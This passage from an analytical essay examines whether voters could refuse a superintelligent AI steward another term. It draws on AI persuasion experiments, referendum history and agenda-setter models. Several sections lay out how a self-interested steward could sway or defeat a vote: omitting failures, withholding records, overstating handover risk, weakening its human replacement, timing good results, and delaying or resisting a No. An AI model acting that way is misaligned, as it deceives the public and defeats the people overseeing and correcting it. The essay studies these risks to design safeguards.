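| Debaters who returned for coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | about 13 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The fourth experiment used real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and talking with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by 7 pence.

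In September 2026, the researchers followed up with participants in the policy experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### Mostly a matter of volume

The AI's main advantage seems to have been how fast it produced facts. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters.

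A much larger study had pointed the same way. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in Britain talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They varied the models' training and instructions to find out what made the difference:

- **Instructions.** Models told to offer facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, and models told simply to be as persuasive as possible by 8.3. Storytelling and appeals to moral values are well-known techniques, but none of the alternatives did as well as facts.
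- **Training for persuasion.** The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade best. Choosing replies this way raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, about as much as a far larger commercial model achieved.
- **Size.** Ten times as much computing power went with 1.6 more points.
- **Personalisation.** Giving the model information about the person added 0.4 points on average, and never more than one.

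The result on personalisation goes against the common fear that an AI would win by knowing each voter's weak spots. But the models in this study had only a person's opinions and some basic facts such as age and party. A steward might hold years of a voter's tax, school and medical records, and nobody has tested how much those would help it persuade them.

Researchers disagree about whether a conversation persuades people more than a single message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found shifts of 2.5 to 4 points and no clear gain from tailoring or interaction over a single generic message. In the 2025 study, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. The second result is probably the better guide because it comes from a much bigger sample.

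The 2025 study also found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the figure for one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to concentrate on facts. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Accuracy may have dropped because a model pressed for many facts runs short of accurate ones.

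### If 60% of voters talk with the steward

Suppose 46% of voters would renew the steward without any campaign. If 60% of all voters discuss the vote with the steward, and support for renewal among them rises by 10 percentage points, total support rises by 6 points (60% of 10). The steward then wins with 52%.

If a No campaign has an equally able AI that talks with just as many voters, the two shifts cancel and the steward loses with 46%. More generally, if *r* is the share of voters a side reaches and *e* is its effect on them, the Yes vote is:

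46 + (*r* × *e* for Yes) − (*r* × *e* for No)

| Situation | Yes vote |
|---|---|
| Nobody campaigns | 46% |
| The steward reaches 60% of voters, with no reply | 52% |
| The No side's AI reaches 10% | 51% |
| The No side's AI reaches 20% | 50% |
| The No side's AI reaches 60% | 46% |
| No reply, but only a third of the steward's effect lasts until polling day | 48% |

The No side therefore needs to reach more than a fifth of voters, but it doesn't need to match the steward's reach. The steward would have an easier time reaching voters because they would already be talking to it about permits and benefits.

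The starting figures are generous to the steward. A net shift of 10 points is at the top of what the election experiments suggest, and those experiments measured voting intentions, not actual votes. As for reach, about half of American adults say they use AI chatbots, and 42% of those users search for information with them, according to Pew figures in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). That is about a fifth of adults, and many of them won't ask about politics. With a reach of 20% and an effect of 4 points, the steward would gain only 0.8 points.

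Participants in the experiments were also paid, and a typical conversation in the 2026 study lasted 14 minutes. Outside a study, people can end the conversation. Those who choose to discuss renewal with the steward may mostly be people who already like it, which would leave it fewer votes to gain. But a steward could talk to the same voter every week, and the researchers don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or increase it.

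The formula assumes that opposing effects simply add up, which is a guess, because none of the experiments above had AIs for both sides talk to the same person about the same question. In debates between AI models, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) found that speaking second was an advantage, so it may matter who talks to voters last. It also found that models were more persuasive when they defended positions that matched their previously measured views. If the No campaign used a copy of the steward's model, and that model leaned towards renewal, the two sides might not be equally persuasive.

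### When voters know it is a campaign

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that promoted a policy for a campaign. A prominent label saying that the content came from an AI made no real difference, presumably because nearly everyone had already realised this. Participants' views shifted 13.1 points with the label and 12.6 without it. Another group also saw the chatbot's instructions, which were to persuade them and not to reveal that goal. Their views shifted only 6.3 points.

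Less specific warnings help too. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two American experiments with 3,208 people. Telling some participants that AI systems can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively reduced the change in their views by about 48%.

In an open renewal campaign, voters would know which side the steward was on, so the halved effect may be more realistic. With an effect of 5 points instead of 10, the steward in the example gains 3 points and loses with 49%. The full effect is more likely where voters don't expect a campaign, such as when someone asks about a late pension payment and the steward answers, then describes how much faster payments have become. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that people may stop noticing a disclosure once they have seen it many times.

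General distrust may offer less protection. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) found that people reported less trust in a model from an out-group country but were persuaded just as much in conversation. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, by contrast, found that people who thought a model was politically biased were harder to persuade. Believing that a model is biased seems to protect people better than distrusting it because of where it comes from.

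### True, false and missing facts

Suppose the steward has run 100 programmes, of which 60 went well and 40 went badly. If it made 37 claims in a conversation, it could mention only successes, and every claim would be true. The voter would conclude that almost everything had gone well. Rand says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026) that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

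The steward could also lie, and voters would be unlikely to notice. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had made things up. Independent fact-checkers with access to the transcripts would do much better. But a ban on lying might not change the result much, because the invented facts in the 2025 study persuaded nobody, and a steward would keep most of its persuasive power without them.

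I worry more about the steward controlling the records than about it lying. If it decides which records to publish, the No campaign may never learn about the 40 failures. The campaign would then have fewer facts to offer, and the number of facts appears to matter a great deal. Cutting the AI from 37 claims to 12 reduced its effect by about 30%, though shorter and slower messages may explain some of that. If the No side's AI were 30% weaker than the steward's and both reached 60% of voters, the Yes vote would be 47.8% instead of 46%. That difference could decide a close vote even if fact-checkers found no false statements.

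Voters can look for facts themselves, but more of them now do this through chatbots. NPR followed a West Virginia man who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. On immigration, ChatGPT described the sitting senator's record in some detail but had little on the challenger, who had published less, and it avoided guessing the challenger's views. That was reasonable, but it shows how an incumbent benefits from a long public record. An AI steward's fallback might exist only as a written plan, which would give a chatbot even less to find.

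Companies don't disclose how their chatbots choose sources, and the answers can be wrong about voting procedures as well as policy. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) covers a study in which researchers tested seven chatbots in October 2026. About 14% of answers on how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 6% could have led somebody to miss a deadline or skip a required step. Anthropic objected that some of the testing may have bypassed its chatbot's safeguards, but the researchers said its ordinary version gave comparable results. An incumbent that supplied the chatbots could affect turnout without mentioning its own record.

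Forbidding the steward to campaign would reduce its influence but might not remove it. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that spoken conversations with an AI shifted people's opinions even when the AI had not been explicitly told to persuade them.

### Does honest persuasion spoil the vote?

Suppose the steward tells the truth, publishes all its records and says openly that it is arguing for its own renewal. There is a good case that this does no harm. Human incumbents routinely defend their records, and the steward probably knows its own record better than anyone. If it stayed silent, voters might know as little about it as Arizona's voters know about most of their 57 judges. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr follow philosophers who think covert influence is objectionable because it hides its purpose, but that objection doesn't apply to a steward that is open about its purpose. If support rises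 from 46% to 52% because people learn that hospital waiting times have fallen, the campaign has informed voters, as campaigns are supposed to.

The opposite case starts from the vote's purpose, which is to keep a steward that has served well and remove one that has served badly. The earlier test measured how often Yes wins when most people privately want a No, so it doesn't detect persuasion that changes what people privately want. But the same formula can be applied to the steward's performance. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the steward has served well or badly, and a good steward wins 95% of the time. If a bad steward wins 30% of the time, a Yes raises the observer's confidence that the steward has served well from 50% to 76%. If persuasion lets a bad steward win 80% of the time, a Yes raises it only to 54%.

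A bad steward could do this honestly, because even a poor record contains plenty of real successes. The experiments give some reason to worry, since chatbots moved Americans towards Harris and towards Trump, and moved Britons' views on hundreds of issues from across the political spectrum. But the experiments don't show that the merits of a case are irrelevant. A useful experiment would have the same AI defend a good record and a bad one and compare the results, which none of these studies did.

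The steward could also lose its majority soon after the vote. If its 6-point gain faded as quickly as opinions did in the 2026 study, less than one point would remain after ten months. Support for a steward that won with 52% would then be back under 47%, with most of its new term left. The effects of human campaigns fade at least as fast, but they usually start smaller.

I think both cases are right about different things. The steward may do nothing wrong by arguing honestly for itself, but the country may still learn very little from the vote about whether the steward deserved to stay. Much depends on whether anyone can answer its arguments. In Chile, both sides' broadcasts were public, so each campaign could respond to what the other had said the night before. A steward's conversations with voters would be private, and each would be different. Even with equal airtime and an equally able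 AI, the No campaign couldn't rebut claims it had never heard. It would need to see those conversations, with the voters' names removed.

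## A renewal vote on a superintelligent steward, step by step

Unlike the AI systems in the persuasion experiments, a steward would already have authority over the people it talked to, and it would be asking to keep that authority. Few people have worked out in detail how a public could refuse it another term.

### The proposals so far

Rost defines a bounded superintelligent authority by five conditions:

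1. An AI system far more capable than any person or human institution, across much of the work of governing, has a defined role in a government with several levels.
2. A constitution limits its authority to a stated field, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty.
3. National, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything else.
4. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the role.
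5. The arrangement ends unless those institutions periodically reauthorize it.

He wants to know what would go wrong if somebody built such a system, and doesn't recommend building one, so he leaves the fifth condition very short. It doesn't specify how often reauthorization happens or what follows a refusal. It also doesn't require a public vote, since parliaments could reauthorize the system.

People worried about AI risk have discussed a looser idea online, in which a future AI would serve a fixed term as a "guardian", in effect a branch of a new world government. When the term ended, people could choose a different AI model or end the system. When somebody asked the chatbot Claude about this role, it gave reassuring answers, including that it would work to make itself unnecessary. A chatbot's answers to leading questions are weak evidence of what a much more powerful system would do in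 office.

Lucas Assis, an independent researcher in Brazil, proposes that emergency powers expire automatically, with no renewal vote. His model is the Roman dictatorship, which gave one man sweeping powers for a short time. In a crisis, two oversight bodies could each vote by a two-thirds majority to give a randomly chosen "warden", human or AI, a cryptographic key that works for 72 hours. Everyone who votes in favour gives up their institutional roles while the outcome is pending, which should discourage casual use. The warden can't extend the key, and faces an inquiry within a day of its expiry.

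Expiry is attractive because the authority ends if nobody acts, so an incumbent gains nothing from apathy. But 72 hours is too short for a permanent job such as running a power grid. Assis says the cryptography makes the warden's virtue irrelevant, which is true only if the warden can't get around the cryptography or persuade the other keyholders. He also accepts that nobody could implement the scheme today.

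Rost writes that no established body of work addresses the idea directly, and none of these proposals describes a renewal campaign.

### Why the checks might fail together

Rost's main argument starts with institutions such as central banks, which have power and expertise that most citizens lack. Three things keep a central bank accountable: it publishes information about its decisions, it has to explain them to legislators, and politicians can replace its leaders. If the published minutes are uninformative, legislators can still question the governor, and if the answers are evasive, they can look at inflation and appoint somebody else.

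This works because legislators and their economists know enough to judge the bank for themselves. If a steward's abilities far exceeded theirs, they might be unable to understand its published reasoning, evaluate its explanations, or tell whether a replacement would do better. Rost argues that legitimacy, accountability and the ability to contest decisions would then fail at once.

Suppose each of three checks would miss a serious abuse 30% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time. But if all three rely on the same experts, they all miss it whenever those experts fail to understand what happened. If that happens 30% of the time, the three checks protect the country no better than one would.

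Authorization then becomes "nominal", in Rost's word. People still vote, but they can't meaningfully contest what the steward does between votes.

An obvious criticism is that he has built this result into his framework. He takes his tests from democratic theory, which expects citizens to understand and challenge those who govern them, and applies these tests to a system he defines as beyond human understanding. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks largely pass on accountability, while courts that use secret algorithms in sentencing partly fail on legitimacy. He also argues that we should state the tests' assumptions openly and ask, for each failure, whether the fault lies with the steward or the theory.

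The mixed results show that the framework isn't rigged against every institution, but they don't fully answer the criticism. Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" when it is large enough to break the mechanisms that now keep institutions in check, so it is true almost by definition that a radical gap would break them. He does usefully show that they would probably break together. Whether a particular steward would be that far beyond its overseers is an empirical question, and the answer could differ by task.

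Rost partly allows for this. He distinguishes reasoning that people can't follow because they lack the tools to inspect it from reasoning that they couldn't follow even with full access. Better research could provide those tools, so if most of a steward's reasoning turned out to be of the first kind, his verdict on legitimacy would be much less severe.

A vote also requires less understanding than his argument might suggest. Patients can leave a surgeon after three bad operations without understanding surgery. To remove a steward, voters need some idea of how well it has done and a way to enforce their decision. Following one renewal from start to finish makes it easier to see where these might fail.

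### The question and the fallback

Imagine a country that has let a steward run its water supply for five years. The steward sets prices, divides water between farms and cities, and decides when to fill reservoirs. Officials must follow its decisions. The steward's mandate ends in June unless voters renew it.

When the ballot question is being written, an honest steward could point out ambiguous wording. A self-interested one could combine its renewal with a cut in water bills, as Russia's government combined Putin's extra terms with pension increases. The country can prevent most such manipulation by settling the wording and the date before the steward takes office.

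But what the wording covers can still change. Rost describes three ways in which a capable system's authority tends to grow:

- Legislatures see it doing well and give it more to do.
- In an emergency it acts beyond its mandate, and people approve afterwards because it worked.
- The limits of its field were vague to begin with, since decisions about water are also decisions about farming and housing.

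Each extension might be lawful and sensible, but after five years "Should the steward's mandate continue?" might also cover crop subsidies and planning permission. Someone who likes the cheap water but hates the planning decisions has only one vote to cover both. An honest steward would ask for separate questions on its added powers, but a self-interested one could leave them under the single question where they had accumulated, without having to bundle anything itself.

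Voters also need to know what would replace the steward. Suppose the fallback is a human water authority, and a typical voter rates another term of the steward at 40, a well-run human authority at 60, and a failed handover at −40. If she puts the chance of a failed handover at 10%, the fallback is worth 50 to her (90% of 60, minus 10% of 40) and she votes No. At 25%, it is worth 35 and she votes Yes. Her vote changes at 20%, where the fallback is worth 40, the same as the steward.

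The steward probably knows more than anyone about how risky the handover would be. An honest steward should report a 25% risk if that is the true figure, even though this helps it win. But a self-interested steward could report 25% when the true risk is 10%, and the voter couldn't tell the difference. It could also raise the true risk to 25% without sabotaging anything, by never recommending money for the human authority's training or equipment. After enough years of reliance, hardly anyone may be left who knows how to run the system without the steward.

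The guardian proposal would let voters choose a different AI model. One big advantage is that the rival's developer would have a reason to campaign for a No. However, the rival might come from the same company or have learned mostly from the current steward's decisions. Voters unhappy with the steward's priorities might then replace it with a system that had nearly the same ones.

### Judging the record

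Some of the steward's record would be easy to judge, because people know whether their taps ran dry and what they paid. An honest steward could make the rest easier to judge by publishing forecasts that independent experts could later compare with what happened.

It is much harder to know what would have happened without the steward. Suppose a drought caused ten days of rationing, and the steward says that a human authority would have needed thirty. That might well be true. Voters could compare their rationing with that of a neighbouring country that had a similar drought and a human authority, but not if every country in the region used the same steward.

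A self-interested steward could also focus on whatever voters were likely to check. It might keep water bills low in June by pumping groundwater faster than rain replaced it, which would leave the voters' children with empty wells. Human governments do similar things before elections. Rost worries that a steward could do it more precisely, because it would be better than its overseers at predicting which figures they would use. The overseers could choose better figures, but they might need the steward's help to know which ones measured what people cared about.

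It could also put its own case to individual voters, and honest persuasion alone might be enough to decide a close vote.

Rost suggests limiting a steward to work that people can judge by results. Running a water supply for five years is a better candidate than managing relations between nuclear powers, where success means that nothing happens and a vote after the one serious failure would be too late. But people would most want a superintelligent steward for problems they can't solve themselves, and those may also be the problems where they can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

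### The count

Counting is probably the step where the capability gap matters least. People can mark paper ballots, count them in public and copy the results sheets without understanding anything about the steward. Chile's independent counts in 1988 would have worked equally well if Pinochet had been much cleverer, provided that he could not change the paper or control the people who counted it.

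An honest steward would have little to contribute to the count and should stay out of it. A self-interested one would have better opportunities to influence the result before the count, especially if it maintained the electoral roll or sent out the voting notices. Facebook's votes showed how much those jobs can matter even when the count is honest.

Secrecy is a harder problem. A secret ballot hides each person's paper, but a steward that had talked with someone for five years could probably guess how they had voted. Even if it threatened no one, some people who depended on it for their water might vote Yes to be safe if they suspected it could identify its opponents. An honest steward could promise not to guess, but voters would have no easy way to check.

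### Carrying out a No

Suppose 54% vote No. Officials then have to stop following the steward's instructions, its operators have to withdraw its access to pumps and records, and the human authority has to take over. An honest steward would help by explaining its current plans and pointing out which decisions are urgent.

A self-interested steward could resist the handover or just delay it. It might argue that the handover wasn't safe yet, ask a court to reinterpret the result, or offer to stay on as an adviser to people who would then follow all its advice. Human incumbents have used most of these methods. After voters refused to let Morales run again, a sympathetic court allowed him to.

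Researchers call an AI system "corrigible" if it accepts correction and shutdown even when it has reasons to resist. Rost sees three obvious ways to make sure that a superintelligent system stays corrigible, and finds a problem with each:

- It could really value accepting limits. But making an AI value the right things is the original alignment problem.
- Its design could make resistance impossible however clever it was. Nobody has shown how to do this for such a capable system.
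- It could be too weak to resist. But then it isn't the system that he set out to study.

He leaves open a fourth possibility, that the system might decide that accepting human control is the best way to govern because it needs people's trust. This would be welcome, but voters would still be relying on the steward's choice.

*From Slaves to Synths?*, a January 2026 paper on superintelligence and legal personality, raises the related question of who is still the regulator once the regulated party surpasses humans. In Chile, Pinochet needed other officers to sign, and they refused. A steward that acts only through human officials has the same weakness, because enough of them can stop obeying. But if it also controls the pumps, the payments and the information officials receive, their refusal may change very little.

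A country can enforce a No vote against a very capable steward even if the steward wants to stay, but an overwhelmingly capable one would leave only if it accepted the result.

### Needless or useless?

These difficulties suggest a simple argument against holding renewal votes at all. If the steward is aligned, meaning that it reliably tries to do what is good for people, the public doesn't need to remove it, so a vote is unnecessary. A vote won't help if the steward isn't aligned, because the steward will manipulate it or ignore the result.

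The same argument would make elections useless for human rulers, since good kings don't need them and tyrants ignore them. It fails because many rulers govern badly but leave when they lose, and others, like Pinochet, would rather stay but can't. Likewise, a renewal vote is useless against a misaligned steward only if the steward can also defeat a No vote.

So there are at least three kinds of steward to consider. The probabilities below are invented.

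| Kind of steward | Chance that the country has it | Chance that the vote removes it | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governs well | 70% | 5% | 3.5% |
| Governs badly, but a No would work | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Governs badly and can defeat a No | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The vote reduces the chance of keeping a bad steward from 30% to 22% and creates a 3.5% chance of removing a good one. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the vote is worth holding. But if the steward is so persuasive that voters remove a bad one only 10% of the time instead of 40%, correct removals fall to 2% and the vote does more harm than good. The vote breaks even at a removal rate of 17.5%. Keeping a bad steward might well be the worse mistake, particularly if it could use the extra term to entrench itself, and the break-even rate would then be lower.

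The case for the vote therefore depends heavily on the middle row. Rost's argument gives reason to think that this row covers fewer cases as the steward becomes more capable. His analysis also assumes that the steward tries to carry out its mandate, so the failures he describes would arise even without a hostile AI.

### Alignment that is partial or drifts

The best reason to expect a sizeable middle row is that alignment comes in degrees. A steward might be honest and willing to leave but give too much weight to cheap water and too little to rivers, and voters could want to replace it for that reason alone.

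The steward might also change over time. Some supporters of the guardian idea see an advantage in appointing a model that no longer learns, because holding power wouldn't change its character. But the country would still change, and the steward could go on serving priorities that voters no longer held. A steward that keeps learning could adapt, but its values might also drift.

This reply works only if the steward stays willing to accept a No whatever else goes wrong. If a learning steward has a 5% chance each term of ceasing to accept defeat, the chance that it has done so by the end of ten terms is about 40%. The public might not notice until it tried to vote the steward out, because a steward that keeps winning honestly never has to show what it would do after a loss.

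Voters also have to notice the drift. They would probably notice a sudden change for the worse in their bills or water supply, but they might well miss a gradual one, especially if the steward supplied most of the figures.

### A steward that wants to know

Even a well-meaning steward might be wrong about what people want, and it could learn this from a vote. A secret ballot is especially useful because people may be polite or cautious when they talk to the system that handles their applications.

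A yes-or-no vote is a rather poor source of information, though. From a 54% No vote, the steward couldn't learn whether people disliked the prices, the planning decisions or the whole idea of AI government. It would learn much more from a good anonymous survey, which could be run every month.

More importantly, this reply doesn't justify making the result binding. A steward that only wanted information could hold an advisory vote and stay whatever the result. People who want a binding vote usually think the decision belongs to them, even if the steward already knows the answer.

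### A kind ruler is still a ruler

The philosopher Philip Pettit has an argument for why it should belong to them. On his account, which Rost uses as one of his tests, freedom requires not only that nobody interferes with you, but that nobody has the unchecked capacity to. The traditional example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give a cruel order, but the slave is not free, because the master could turn cruel tomorrow and the slave could do nothing about it.

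A benevolent steward that nobody can remove is in the position of a master. If Pettit is right, a working renewal vote still matters even when the steward is perfectly aligned and would always win, because the vote makes the steward's position depend on the public's permission.

But Pettit's argument also sets a high standard for the vote. If a steward could ignore the result and chooses not to, the public still depends on its goodwill. The slave isn't much freer if the master promises to hold a vote every five years. Rost argues that when an ordinary institution has too much unchecked power, reformers can change its rules or replace its officials, but new rules may not remove power that comes from the gap in ability itself. Pettit's argument is therefore a good reply to the claim that the vote is needless, but not to the claim that it is useless.

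Some people will also reject the premise. If a steward prevented thousands of deaths a year and never abused its position, they might think those benefits outweighed its unused power to do harm. Pettit's view doesn't determine how many lives a country should give up for the ability to dismiss its ruler, and people who care about both will have to weigh one against the other.

A more practical version of the reply concerns acceptance. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that alignment is different from legitimacy, which he defines as the belief, among those subject to power, that others exercise it rightfully, and that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a full-blown legitimacy crisis. His main evidence is social media, where platforms gave far more people a chance to speak, but people still angrily asked why a few companies should make the rules.

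Abiri wants three things from institutions that govern through AI. People should recognise the body that writes the rules as theirs, they should be given reasons they can understand, and they should have a real way to challenge decisions. A renewal vote could help with the first. It might also make a good steward more effective, because people are more likely to cooperate with a decision when they think the procedure was proper.

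But a bad vote can also convince people that a steward is legitimate. Rulers hold plebiscites partly to create that belief, and a persuasive steward might be very good at creating it. Abiri's requirement that people have a real way to challenge decisions helps to rule this out, but it again raises the question of whether people can challenge something they don't understand.

### Albania's minister, one year on

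Diella, Albania's AI "minister", has had the title for more than a year but seems to have done little governing. In September 2026 the head of Albania's procurement agency said the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished its technical specifications, according to El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026). Diella has no staff, budget or building of its own.

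The Constitutional Court published its full reasons on 9 November 2026, a month after rejecting the opposition's case. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court described Diella as a tool for processing data about public tenders, with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. The rules on who may become a minister didn't apply because Diella wasn't one. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

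The court also set out principles for any use of AI by public bodies. Institutions must supervise the system and be able to suspend it if somebody may have manipulated its data. Responsibility always stays with the official who holds the legal power, according to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026). Under those principles, Albania could not appoint a steward without changing its constitution, because a steward's decisions would bind officials instead of assisting them.

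Rama now says much the same. He told the United Nations General Assembly on 25 September that "no machine carries democratic legitimacy" and that every decision with public impact needs a named person who can answer for it (Zëri's *Rama*, 2026). In November he announced a second procurement system, Gjoni, and promised that anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*.

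One advantage of this arrangement is that Albanians who dislike Diella don't need a renewal vote, because they can vote against the government that uses it. Voters can blame Rama for the system's mistakes, and he faces political rivals. A separate vote on an AI becomes necessary only when its authority no longer depends on a politician whom voters can remove.

Diella's first year also points to the risk that the people who maintain a steward could shape its decisions without facing a vote themselves. Prosecutors are investigating the state agency that built and runs Diella over allegedly rigged tenders worth tens of millions of euros, and the agency's director is under house arrest. There is no sign that anyone used Diella in the alleged scheme. Rama told the UN that the greater danger was an AI that perfectly obeyed the wrong individual, according to Mesazhi's *Rama*. If that happened, voters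 could replace the steward and leave the same individual in charge of its successor.

### Would people vote for one?

AI candidates have done badly so far. In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions, and won 327 votes. Steve Endacott, a British businessman, stood for Parliament that year as "AI Steve" and won 179 votes. In both cases the legal candidate was a human, so voters could have held him responsible if he had won.

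Surveys have found more interest in the idea than those results suggest. In 2021 IE University in Spain reported that 51% of Europeans surveyed would give some parliamentary seats to an algorithm. That was before ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to opinion now, and people may say yes partly to complain about politicians. Giving an AI a few seats among hundreds is also a much smaller step than giving it binding authority. A better survey would describe a steward that had already governed for five years, name the fallback, and ask people whether they would vote to remove the steward and whether they thought it would leave if it lost.

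## What the cases share, and the conditions for a real contest

The votes described so far differed in who chose the question, who counted the ballots and what happened after a No. The table gives twelve of them rough grades on seven conditions. "Doubtful" means that Yes won but a No might well have had no effect.

| Vote | Date and question set by others | One matter per question | Fallback known | Secret ballot | Independent count | Both sides funded and heard | No final and carried out |
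|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, 1988 (lost) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France, 1969 (lost) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Uruguay, 1980 (lost) | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Venezuela, 2007 (lost) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Bolivia, 2016 (lost) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Iowa justices, 2010 (lost) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mainly the No side | Yes |
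| France, 1802 (won) | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Doubtful |
| Chile, 1980 (won) | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Doubtful |
| Venezuela, 2009 (won) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Doubtful |
| Russia, 2020 (won) | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Doubtful |
| Most American judges (won) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Neither side | Yes |
| Facebook, December 2012 (overruled a No) | No | No | Yes | Unclear | Partly | No | No |

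Chile gets a Yes for the date because Pinochet could hardly move it by 1988, although his own government had written the rules.

Every incumbent who lost faced a secret ballot, a count he didn't fully control and opponents who could make their case. France in 1802, Chile in 1980 and Russia in 2020 had no independent count and no fair campaign, and their ballots were open or only doubtfully secret. Most American judges face votes that lack only the campaign. Venezuela fits less well, because Chávez lost in 2007 and won in 2009, although the two votes have similar grades. He was popular and had found a better question for the second vote. Meeting the conditions therefore makes it possible for an incumbent to lose without making it likely.

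Four of the six losing incumbents, or their governments, had chosen the question and date, so a No can win even without taking those choices away from the incumbent. Doing so probably matters mainly for votes that never took place, because rulers who control the calendar avoid votes they expect to lose. Finality doesn't affect who wins on the day either, but without it Chávez and Morales both got around their defeats.

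Twelve hand-picked votes can't prove much. Defeats are famous because they are rare, so they make up far too much of the table, and it is easy to grade a vote generously when you know that the ruler lost. The conditions also tend to occur together. A country with honest counting usually has secret ballots and legal opposition parties too, so the table can't show which of them made it possible for the ruler to lose.

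### What a bad fallback is worth

Voters may know exactly what will follow a No vote and still find that outcome unbearable. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) shows how much this helps whoever writes the proposal. In its example, a school official proposes a budget that residents can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a level fixed by law. The official, called the agenda setter, wants the largest budget that will pass.

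The same reasoning applies to a steward that proposes its own next mandate. Put the steward's power on a scale where 0 means that it has none and a human authority runs things adequately. Numbers below 0 mean that the steward is gone and the human authority can't cope. The median voter, who stands in the middle when voters line up by how much power they would give the steward, wants 4. She accepts any proposal that is no further from 4 than the fallback is. If the fallback is *f*, and *f* is below 4, the most the steward can get is 4 + (4 − *f*), or 8 − *f*:

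| Fallback | Distance from 4 | Most the steward can get |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 |
| −2 | 6 | 10 |

If the fallback is −2, she votes for a steward with two and a half times the power she wants. Nobody has lied to her or miscounted her ballot. She is no better off than under the fallback, because 10 and −2 are equally far from the 4 she wants.

Romer and Rosenthal conclude from this that a large majority of residents may be better off if officials can levy some tax without asking them, because voting No would then no longer leave them without schools.

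Oregon provides a test. For years, the law tied what a school district could levy without a vote to a base from 1916, raised by 6% a year. This fallback was often zero or very low, and it varied widely between districts for reasons that current officials didn't control. From 1987 to 1990, a new rule guaranteed at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this sharply limited officials' ability to use the fallback as a threat.

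The model assumes that the setter knows what voters want and always wants more. Neither assumption has to be true of a steward, and the second isn't true of every school official. In a study of 544 New York districts, Romer, Rosenthal and Munley found that large districts behaved more like budget-maximisers, while proposals in small ones were closer to what the median voter wanted.

The assumption that the law fixes the fallback is more worrying, because the fallback can change in practice. A steward that lets the human authority decay from 3 to 1 gains two points of power at the next vote. If the country spends enough on a working replacement to raise the fallback from −2 to 3, the most power the steward can get falls from 10 to 5, even if nobody uses the replacement.

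### Who sets the date and the question

The Council of Europe's *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022) is the closest thing to an official list of conditions. The Venice Commission, a group of constitutional lawyers who advise European governments, began this revision of an older code after member states held a series of referendums, most of which aimed to concentrate power and weaken parliamentary control. A report to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2024) recommended endorsing the revised code. The code isn't about renewal votes or AI, but much of it applies to a renewal vote on an AI steward.

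Under the code, an impartial body checks that the question is clear and not leading, and approves the final wording. Governments shouldn't write special rules for a particular vote, as Russia did in 2020, and changes to the basic rules shouldn't apply for a year. At least four weeks, and preferably several months, must pass between calling a referendum and holding it; Kazakhstan's voters got about a month in 2026.

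The impartial body would also have to be independent of the company that built the steward. Abiri discusses Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like panel that reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. He thinks such panels can make decisions less arbitrary but can't justify the company's power to make them. An electoral board appointed by the steward's developer would have the same problem.

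A fixed date also lets a very capable steward prepare for the vote, for example by keeping water bills low that month. One answer is to draw the date by lot from the last year of the term and announce it three months ahead. The steward would then have to perform well for most of that year. But volunteers and donors also like to know when they will be needed, and an uncertain date could hurt them more than the steward.

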